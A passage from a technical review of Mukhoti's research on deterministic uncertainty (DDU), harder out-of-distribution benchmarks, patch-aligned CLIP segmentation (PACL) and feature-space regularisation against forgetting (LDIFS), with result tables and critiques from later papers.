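DDU pursues this property with residual connections and spectral normalisation. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block computes $x + g(x)$. Spectral normalisation rescales a layer's weights to limit how far the layer can stretch distances. If $g$ stretches them by a factor of at most $c$, the whole block satisfies

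$$\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\| \;\ge\; (1-c)\,\|x_1-x_2\|$$

With $c = 0.5$, for example, the block can shrink a distance by half at most.

After training the network with cross-entropy, an engineer runs the training images through it again and fits a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to each class, using the mean and covariance of that class's features. The density of a new image is the sum of these Gaussians evaluated at the image's features, each weighted by how common its class is. This step needs no examples of unfamiliar images.

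If the density of a new image falls below a threshold set from the training data, DDU flags the image as unfamiliar, and users should ignore the predicted class. Otherwise, the softmax entropy shows whether the image is clear or ambiguous.

As a small example, take a single feature and two equally common classes, with means of −2 and 2 and a variance of 1.

| Feature value | Density | Probability of the class at 2 | Result |
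|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.9997 | Familiar and clear |
| 0 | 0.054 | 0.5 | Familiar but ambiguous |
| 10 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | almost exactly 1 | Unfamiliar |

By class probability alone, the point at 10 would be the most trustworthy of the three. Its density shows that it is far from anything in the training data. But if feature collapse moved this input from 10 to 2, its density would be 0.20 and DDU would miss it.

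In this example, the class probabilities come from the Gaussians, but DDU takes them from the softmax layer. Cross-entropy trains that layer to predict the classes, while Gaussians fitted to the features do not generally give calibrated class probabilities. Engineers can also apply temperature scaling to the softmax without changing the density.

### How well it detects unfamiliar images

Density separated Dirty-MNIST from Fashion-MNIST with an AUROC of 99.91% using a spectrally normalised ResNet-18, compared with 89.01% for VGG-16 and 71.41% for LeNet, two older networks without residual connections. The main experiment used a larger network, Wide-ResNet-28-10, trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives percentages averaged over 25 runs. DUQ and SNGP are earlier single-pass methods with special output layers.

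| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 95.98 | 94.44 | 89.39 | 88.42 |
| DUQ | 94.60 | 93.71 | 85.92 | 86.83 |
| SNGP | 96.04 | 94.00 | 91.13 | 89.97 |
| Density without spectral normalisation | 95.98 | 96.08 | 90.94 | 90.62 |
| DDU | 95.97 | 97.86 | 91.34 | 91.07 |
| Five-network ensemble, predictive entropy | 96.59 | 97.73 | 92.13 | 90.06 |
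| Five-network ensemble, mutual information | 96.59 | 97.18 | 91.33 | 90.90 |

DDU uses one network instead of the ensemble's five and performs about as well. Its lead on SVHN is smaller than the reported margins of error, and the ensemble does better on CIFAR-100 and classifies more accurately.

Predictive entropy also beats mutual information on two of the three datasets, which seems to contradict the case against entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues explain that these datasets contain few ambiguous images, so there is little aleatoric uncertainty to confuse the results. That is plausible, but it also means the main experiment hardly tests whether DDU can separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

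Active learning tests this more directly. The model starts with a few labelled images and repeatedly selects others for a person to label. It should choose unfamiliar images, because labels on inherently ambiguous ones are wasted. On ordinary MNIST, DDU needed 160 labelled images to reach 90% accuracy, compared with 245 for softmax entropy. A three-network ensemble needed 185 using predictive entropy and 155 using mutual information. When the pool contained 60 ambiguous digits for every ordinary one, DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while softmax entropy peaked at about 50%.

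Later in 2021, Mukhoti, van Amersfoort, Torr and Gal extended DDU to semantic segmentation, using the same Gaussians at every pixel position to save memory. They reported that on the Pascal VOC 2012 dataset, DDU gave better uncertainty estimates than MC dropout and deep ensembles, with much less computation.

Results on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, were far weaker. With ResNet-50, DDU had the highest AUROC against the deliberately difficult ImageNet-O images, but at 59.44% it was not much better than guessing. The mutual information of a three-network ensemble scored 55.46%, and softmax entropy scored 50.65%.

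### Does spectral normalisation prevent feature collapse?

The mathematical justification for spectral normalisation does not apply to the networks that DDU uses. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, pointed out that a function whose output has fewer dimensions than its input cannot be bi-Lipschitz. A CIFAR image contains 3,072 numbers and Wide-ResNet-28-10 reduces it to 640 features, so no positive lower bound on the ratio of feature distance to input distance can hold for every pair of inputs.

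In the Dirty-MNIST experiments, the normalisation was also too weak for the residual-block inequality to be useful. The lower bound is positive only if $c$ is below 1, but Mukhoti and his co-authors chose a coefficient of 3 by cross-validation, which makes it negative. The DDU paper cites Smith and colleagues as evidence that spectral normalisation does lead to the bi-Lipschitz property, even though van Amersfoort and Gal co-wrote both papers.

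Smith and colleagues offer a partial defence. These networks shrink an image by dropping pixels at regular intervals, which removes fine detail but can keep broad shapes. The researchers proved that if two images differ mainly in their broad shapes and $c$ is below 1, a residual block preserves at least a fixed share of that difference.

In his doctoral thesis, *Structure and Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Smith (2022) tested a condition behind this result on Fashion-MNIST. With spectral normalisation coefficients below 1, he found no violations. With a coefficient of 3, the condition held in 98% to 100% of cases, depending on the block, and without spectral normalisation it held in 86% to 100%. By searching deliberately, he also found images that differed at the network's input layer but had nearly the same features.

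These results suggest that residual connections account for much of the benefit, and DDU's own tests partly support this. When CIFAR-100 supplied the unfamiliar inputs, density without spectral normalisation achieved about four-fifths of DDU's gain over softmax entropy. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, adding spectral normalisation made no difference on SVHN but raised AUROC on Tiny ImageNet from 78.13% to 83.13%. Spectral normalisation clearly helps in some cases, but the original theory doesn't explain why.

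### Changed conditions and disputed definitions

A familiar object, such as a car, can also appear in unfamiliar conditions, such as fog. DDU was better than the other single-pass methods at telling CIFAR-10 images from artificially corrupted copies. But a detector scores well on this test by flagging every corrupted image, even those the network still classifies correctly. Users usually need to know how much less accurate the network has become.

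Janis Postels and colleagues tested this in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022). They found that single-pass methods detected OoD inputs well but were poorly calibrated when conditions changed gradually. One could fairly reply that DDU uses density only to rank images by familiarity, not to estimate the chance of an error, but this leaves users without a reliable estimate of that chance.

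*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) makes the more basic objection that researchers use "epistemic uncertainty" for several different quantities, including mutual information, variance and DDU's density. They often want to know how much a prediction's uncertainty would fall with unlimited further data. Mutual information only estimates this, and the estimate can be badly wrong when data is scarce, even in very simple models.

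Density is further from that goal. In the earlier example, adding training images at 10 would raise the density there, but the network might keep predicting the same class with the same confidence. Low density therefore shows that an input is unfamiliar but doesn't measure how much more data would change the prediction.

The paper proposes starting from the decision someone has to make and the loss from getting it wrong. If the task is to predict a number and the loss is the squared error, the right measure of uncertainty is variance. If the task is to give probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the right measure is entropy. How much of the uncertainty is reducible depends on which new data people would collect and how the model would learn from it.

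The same paper explains why mutual information can still be useful. In its simple examples, mutual information is a better measure of what the model would learn from the next label than of what it would gain in the long run, and active learning depends mostly on the next few labels. DDU's active learning results also hold regardless of what researchers call density. The objection mainly weakens the claim that DDU splits uncertainty into two well-defined parts.

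### Building harder tests

All these results depend on which unfamiliar images researchers choose. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argued that the usual choices were arbitrary and had become too easy. This work, which began during Mukhoti's first Meta internship, sorts OoD images into three kinds:

- **Shifted** images look different from the training data but show the same classes.
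- **Near OoD** images look similar to the training data but belong to none of its classes.
- **Far OoD** images differ in both appearance and class.

They generated the first two kinds with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator makes images and a second network tries to tell them from real ones. To control appearance, they used LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that agrees well with human judgment. To control meaning, they used the mutual information of an ensemble, on the assumption that networks disagree more about images from unknown classes. For Near OoD images, the generator minimizes

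$$L = L_{\text{GAN}} + \lambda_p\,\text{LPIPS} - \lambda_s\,I$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, and $\lambda_p$ and $\lambda_s$ set the weights of the last two terms. This favors images that look familiar but divide the ensemble. For Shifted images, the generator alters real photographs and both signs are reversed. For Near OoD, the team kept only images with mutual information in a middle range, to exclude both familiar images and ones too unlike the training data.

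The table compares AUROC on a conventional test and on Near OoD images. The Mahalanobis method is closely related to DDU. It fits one Gaussian per class but gives them all the same covariance. DDU was not tested. ViT-L-16 is a large vision transformer, a newer type of network, pre-trained on a much larger image collection.

| Training data | Detector | Conventional test | Near OoD |
|---|---|---|---|
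| MNIST | ResNet-18, softmax entropy | 99.16 (Fashion-MNIST) | 73.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet, Mahalanobis | 91.15 (CIFAR-100) | 81.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet ensemble, predictive entropy | 91.78 (CIFAR-100) | 86.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L-16, Mahalanobis | 99.17 (CIFAR-100) | 89.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide-ResNet ensemble, predictive entropy | 82.65 (CIFAR-10) | 62.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-L-16, Mahalanobis | 95.31 (CIFAR-10) | 84.72 |
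| ImageNet | ViT-L-16, softmax entropy | 91.36 (ImageNet-O) | 84.70 |

Shifted images keep their class, so the team measured calibration instead. Wide-ResNet's expected calibration error on CIFAR-10 averaged 11.92% across standard corruptions at their highest intensity, but was 49.64% on Shifted images.

That second figure should be read with caution. The generator favors images on which an ensemble agrees, and Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that this encourages confident predictions. If overconfidence accounts for the whole error, the network misclassified at least about half the images. The researchers used another ensemble to check that the images still showed their original classes, but human judgments would be more convincing.

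The Near OoD images often consist of familiar patches in a strange order and do not look like real objects. Mukhoti and his co-authors defend them by noting that models that do well on them also tend to do well on conventional tests. In one exception, using the Mahalanobis method, the Wide-ResNet network beats Inception-v3 on both SVHN and CIFAR-100 but scores lower on Near OoD images, 81.78% to 83.76%.

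The evidence that the images are useful for training is stronger. When the team trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and also taught it to spread its probabilities evenly on Near OoD images, its AUROC on Tiny ImageNet rose from 79.52% to 84.40%. With CIFAR-10 images instead, it rose to 83.11%.

### Where density-based detection stands

Low density is not always a reliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, discuss how this sign fails in models that estimate image density directly, and argue for comparing two likelihoods instead. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) links some of these failures to unfamiliar images that are less varied than the training data. Adding a little random noise to SVHN images raised AUROC to nearly 100%. The experiment added noise only to images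 already known to be unfamiliar, so it helps explain the failure but is not a usable detector.

DDU avoids some of these difficulties by measuring the density of features instead of pixels, but it depends on what the classifier has learned. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained only on familiar classes cannot be expected to recognize unfamiliar inputs, and they see no simple fix. For example, a network that separates cats from dogs may confidently misclassify an airplane if the airplane has features that distinguish the two animals.

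DDU's residual connections and spectral normalisation partly address this problem by helping to preserve information that classification alone might discard. They can't preserve all of it, and the density reflects only differences that remain in the features. DDU is therefore a good way to rank images by familiarity and takes little compute, but a high density does not guarantee that an image is familiar.

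## Adapting large pre-trained vision models to new tasks

The classifiers in the earlier sections can only assign inputs to a fixed list of classes. Mukhoti's later work starts from foundation models, large models pre-trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. During his 2022 internship at Meta, he worked on getting such a model to locate objects in images. At Oxford, he measured what such a model loses during fine-tuning.

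### Why CLIP cannot locate objects

Both projects use CLIP, an OpenAI model with an image encoder and a text encoder that each turn their input into a vector. OpenAI trained the encoders on 400 million captioned images from the internet, raising the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) between each image and its caption and lowering it between mismatched images and captions. To classify an image, a user encodes a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" for each candidate class and picks the phrase whose vector is most similar to the image's. This method, called zero-shot classification, needs no labelled examples, and the user can change the list of classes at any time.

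The image encoder is usually a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and computes a vector for each patch, plus a summary vector for the whole picture. Training compares only the summary vector with the caption, so a picture can match "a cat on a lawn" even if none of its patch vectors matches "cat". In *Open Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation with Patch Aligned Contrastive Learning*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured this gap on Pascal VOC, where every pixel has a class label, by classifying single patches the way CLIP classifies whole pictures. The ViT-B/16 version of CLIP got 52.49% of patches right, while the larger ViT-L/14, which is better at whole pictures, got only 27.91%.

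CLIP's patch vectors have no reliable connection to words, but patches of the same class still tend to have similar vectors. When the team used cosine similarity to judge whether two patches showed the same class, the AUROC was 76% for CLIP's ViT-B/16 model, 65% for its ViT-L/14 model and 60% for DINO, a vision model trained without captions.

### Matching words to patches

Patch Aligned Contrastive Learning (PACL) builds that connection by changing the compatibility function, the formula that scores a picture against a caption during training. Let $v_i$ be the vector of patch $i$ and $t$ the vector of the caption. PACL computes

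$$a_i = \frac{e^{v_i \cdot t}}{\sum_j e^{v_j \cdot t}}, \qquad \hat{v} = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad \hat{\phi} = \frac{\hat{v} \cdot t}{\|\hat{v}\|\,\|t\|}$$

The weight $a_i$ is large for patches that resemble the caption, $\hat{v}$ is the weighted sum of the patches, and $\hat{\phi}$ is the new score. Suppose a picture has a cat patch with vector (1, 0) and a grass patch with vector (0, 1), and the caption "cat" has vector (1, 0). The weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the score is 0.94, compared with 0.71 for a plain average of the two patches.

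The captions don't specify which patch shows the cat, but grass also appears in many pictures whose captions don't include the word "cat". Over millions of pairs, the best way to raise the scores of correct captions is therefore to move cat patches towards "cat". After training, an engineer compares every patch with every class name and labels each region with the best match. Patch classification accuracy rose to 96.51% for ViT-B/16 and 95.33% for ViT-L/14.

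The team kept both CLIP encoders frozen and trained only a small network of about 1.1 million parameters that converts the patch vectors. They trained it on about 30 million captioned pictures from three public collections, with no region labels. For finer detail at test time, they cut each picture into overlapping patches that start every 4 pixels instead of every 16. On Pascal VOC, they treated pixels with high predictive entropy as background, a small use of the uncertainty measures from Mukhoti's earlier work.

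The table gives the overlap with the true regions (mean intersection-over-union) in percent. Pascal VOC has 20 classes, Pascal Context 59, COCO Stuff 171 and ADE20K 150.

| Method | Region data used in training | Pascal VOC | Pascal Context | COCO Stuff | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unmodified | None | 8.4 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| ViL-Seg | None | 34.4 | 16.3 | 16.4 | – |
| GroupViT | None | 52.3 | 22.4 | 24.3 | – |
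| LSeg | Labelled regions | 52.3 | – | – | – |
| OpenSeg | Outlines without class names | 72.2 | 48.2 | – | 28.6 |
| PACL | None | 72.3 | 50.1 | 38.8 | 31.4 |

PACL matched or beat OpenSeg without any outlines, which are expensive to draw. Its 20-point lead over GroupViT on Pascal VOC is harder to interpret, because GroupViT started from scratch, while PACL started from CLIP, which had already been trained on 400 million image-text pairs. When Mukhoti and his co-authors trained PACL from scratch on the two datasets used for GroupViT, it scored 64.5, still about 12 points ahead, though PACL had the larger encoder.

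The scores also came from different papers with different test procedures, and ViL-Seg's figures cover only some of the classes. *Learning To Generate Text Grounded Mask for Open World Semantic Segmentation* (2023), from the same CVPR conference, re-tested recent models under a single procedure for a fair comparison and reported a new best result on eight datasets. It is therefore uncertain how PACL ranked among the models of its time. The comparison with unmodified CLIP is more reliable because both used the same encoder.

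PACL's results on whole-image classification were mixed. With ViT-B/16, zero-shot accuracy rose on 10 of 12 datasets, including from 68.73% to 73.61% on ImageNet, but fell from 63.5% to 60.7% on Stanford Cars. With ViT-L/14, it rose on seven.

### What fine-tuning erases

Freezing CLIP's encoder preserves what it has learned but limits its performance on unfamiliar tasks. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, training only a new last layer on the frozen encoder gives 65.47% accuracy, while fine-tuning the whole encoder gives 97.30%. In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) asked what CLIP loses on other tasks when it is fine-tuned this way.

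They defined concept forgetting as a loss of the ability to recognize things outside the new task. Accuracy on the new task says nothing about it, and usually rises while forgetting happens. Nor can researchers simply repeat the original training task, because CLIP's training data is private and far too broad to test in full. The team therefore chose other datasets as probes. For a probe dataset $D$, they froze the encoder, trained a linear classifier on its features and measured the test accuracy $A_{\text{LP}}$. With $f_0$ as the original encoder and $f$ as the fine-tuned one, the change is

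$$\Delta_{\text{LP}} = A_{\text{LP}}(f, D) - A_{\text{LP}}(f_0, D)$$

A negative value means forgetting. After ordinary fine-tuning on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, $\Delta_{\text{LP}}$ was −9.78 points on CIFAR-100.

Zero-shot accuracy can fall much more than accuracy with a linear classifier. Fine-tuning the image encoder alone moves its vectors away from the text encoder's, so the class names may stop matching the images even when the features still separate the classes. The same EuroSAT model lost 28.44 points of zero-shot accuracy on RESISC45, a set of aerial scenes, but only 2.16 points with a linear classifier. The linear test is better for checking whether the features survive, but it understates the damage for anyone who uses CLIP through text, because they have no labelled examples to train a new classifier.

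*Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (2024) makes a similar distinction for classifiers fine-tuned on only some of their classes. The models could still tell the other classes apart, sometimes better than before, but scored the fine-tuned classes too high. Adding a constant to the other classes' scores recovered many correct answers, so some apparent forgetting is easy to undo. The skewed scores can't explain the losses that Mukhoti and his supervisors measured, though, because they trained a new classifier for each probe.

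### Keeping weights close or features close

The team fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ten datasets, which also included textures (DTD), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and handwritten digits. They compared six existing methods:

- **Ordinary fine-tuning** trains the image encoder and a last layer together, using cross-entropy. The last layer starts from the text vectors of the class names.
- **LP-FT** trains the last layer alone before fine-tuning everything. *Fine-Tuning without Distortion* recommends this order because full fine-tuning can distort pre-trained information.
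- **FLYP** fine-tunes both encoders with CLIP's original type of loss. The team also tested a version that uses cross-entropy.
- **L2SP** adds a penalty for moving the encoder's weights $\theta$ away from their starting values $\theta_0$. The team tested it with both ways of starting the last layer.

The L2SP loss is

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. L2SP forgot the least of the existing methods, but often learned the new task less well.

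Networks with close weights can still behave differently. Suppose a network computes a feature as $w_1 w_2 x$, with weights of 1 and 4. Changing the weights to 4 and 1 moves them a squared distance of 18 but leaves the feature at $4x$. Changing them to 1.5 and 4 moves them only 0.25, but the feature becomes $6x$. L2SP would penalize the harmless change 72 times as heavily as the harmful one.

The team's own method, LDIFS (short for ℓ2 distance in feature space), penalizes changes in the features instead:

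$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|\Phi_\theta(x_i) - \Phi_{\theta_0}(x_i)\|^2$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the training images for the new task, and $\Phi$ joins the normalized features from five points in the network into one vector of 192,000 numbers. Using only the last layer worked much worse. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty also uses distances in feature space, but it compares a new image with the training images, while LDIFS compares two versions of a network on the same image.

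Each cell of the table gives accuracy on the new task, then the average $\Delta_{\text{LP}}$ on the other datasets. L2SP and LDIFS start from a last layer trained in advance, as in LP-FT.

| Fine-tuned on | Ordinary | L2SP | LP-FT | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 83.48 / −1.56 | 83.87 / +0.47 | 84.95 / −0.63 | 85.26 / −0.18 |
| DTD | 77.18 / −3.01 | 74.63 / +0.01 | 72.18 / −1.76 | 75.27 / +0.53 |
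| EuroSAT | 98.76 / −5.72 | 98.20 / −0.85 | 98.87 / −3.75 | 98.22 / +1.32 |
| GTSRB | 98.52 / −5.90 | 95.00 / +1.18 | 98.53 / −0.94 | 97.81 / +1.27 |
| SVHN | 97.30 / −11.12 | 96.54 / −2.11 | 97.50 / −8.73 | 96.95 / −0.29 |
| ImageNet | 82.02 / −1.26 | 80.78 / −0.10 | 82.12 / −0.87 | 82.21 / +0.35 |
| Mean of all ten | 91.90 / −4.37 | 90.69 / +0.29 | 91.55 / −2.59 | 91.66 / +0.86 |

LDIFS removes nearly all the forgetting and lowers accuracy by only about a quarter of a point on average. Its advantage over L2SP in forgetting is much smaller, and the team ran each combination only once, so a difference of half a point could be noise. Its advantage in accuracy on the new task is more convincing, at almost a point on average and 2.81 points on GTSRB. L2SP also depends heavily on the starting point. When the last layer starts from the text vectors, L2SP's mean $\Delta_{\text{LP}}$ falls from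 +0.29 to −1.56, while LDIFS's falls only to +0.53.

The penalty is computed only on images from the new task, so it does not directly protect features on other images. Still, a model fine-tuned with LDIFS on EuroSAT also kept its features close to the original model's on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. Results were similar for three other types of vision model, and larger models forgot less.

### Learning several tasks in a row

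The team also fine-tuned CLIP on three tasks in sequence. One test used SVHN, then CIFAR-10, then RESISC45. The table shows the final accuracy on each task and the average change in accuracy on six other datasets, relative to the best earlier model in the sequence. Joint training, which reuses the data from all earlier tasks at every step, normally serves as an upper limit.

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | RESISC45 | Change on six others |
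|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 90.29 | 95.25 | 95.30 | −5.08 |
| L2SP | 91.93 | 97.26 | 93.44 | −0.01 |
| LDIFS | 96.68 | 97.41 | 95.00 | +0.10 |
| Joint training | 97.04 | 97.76 | 95.19 | −4.74 |

Joint training preserves performance on the three tasks whose data it reuses, but not the rest of what CLIP learned. LDIFS does almost as well on those tasks and also preserves the rest. On the other two sequences, LDIFS changed average performance on other datasets by −0.23 and +0.23 points. Five established methods for learning tasks in sequence lost between 2.8 and 4.2 points.

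### Limits and a rival measure

Mukhoti and his co-authors list several limits of LDIFS. It requires tuning $\lambda$, which they chose by accuracy on the new task and set to 10 for all the reported results. Because they did not choose it by measuring forgetting, a different $\lambda$ might preserve more. The five points that supply the features are fixed, and nobody knows which layers hold which concepts. LDIFS also preserves any biases or other unwanted behavior in the original model. The team had not tested language models, and they had no basic definition of a "concept" beyond performance on a dataset.

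*Proxy-FDA* (Huang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) challenged the choice of distance. Its method tries to preserve which images are neighbors in feature space, but lets each image's features move. It moved the features further than LDIFS did but caused less forgetting, with a mean $\Delta_{\text{LP}}$ of +1.54 against +0.86, and gave slightly higher accuracy on the new tasks. Feature distance is therefore a useful but inexact guide to forgetting. The LDIFS figures in this comparison are identical to those from 2023, so they do not independently confirm the original result.

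### Forgetting in language models

Language models also forget during fine-tuning, and limiting changes in their behavior helps. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) had a model generate text before fine-tuning, then penalized changes in its next-word probabilities on that text. The penalty was the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, the penalty almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Training the model on another developer's pre-training text, without the penalty, made forgetting worse. A likely reason is that the model had to learn the new text as well as the new task.

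This approach resembles LDIFS, but it compares outputs instead of internal features and uses text from outside the new task. It also depends on the model having spare capacity, as LDIFS probably does. A very small model trained on 17,000 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter had little spare capacity and could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same kind trained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without that loss.

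Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, report a closer parallel to the 2023 finding. They found that the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured only on the new task, determines how much the model forgets elsewhere. Models forgot less after reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own scored answers, than after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, because reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, saw the same difference in Llama and Qwen models and also traced it to training on the model's own answers. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) uses a very simple model to suggest that even correct examples can cause forgetting if training also fits their style, because this can shift the boundaries between answers.

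How much a model forgets during supervised fine-tuning also depends on the training settings. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that models forget far less than earlier work had reported when researchers choose the settings with retention in mind. Supervised fine-tuning then competes well with self-distillation fine-tuning, which other researchers had introduced to avoid forgetting. Marek and colleagues found that lower learning rates reduce forgetting in language models but require more training steps. The 2023 vision experiments used the same learning rate for every method, so CLIP might have forgotten less under ordinary fine-tuning with a lower rate. Similarly, Monte Carlo dropout did better once Mukhoti trained and tuned it properly in 2018.
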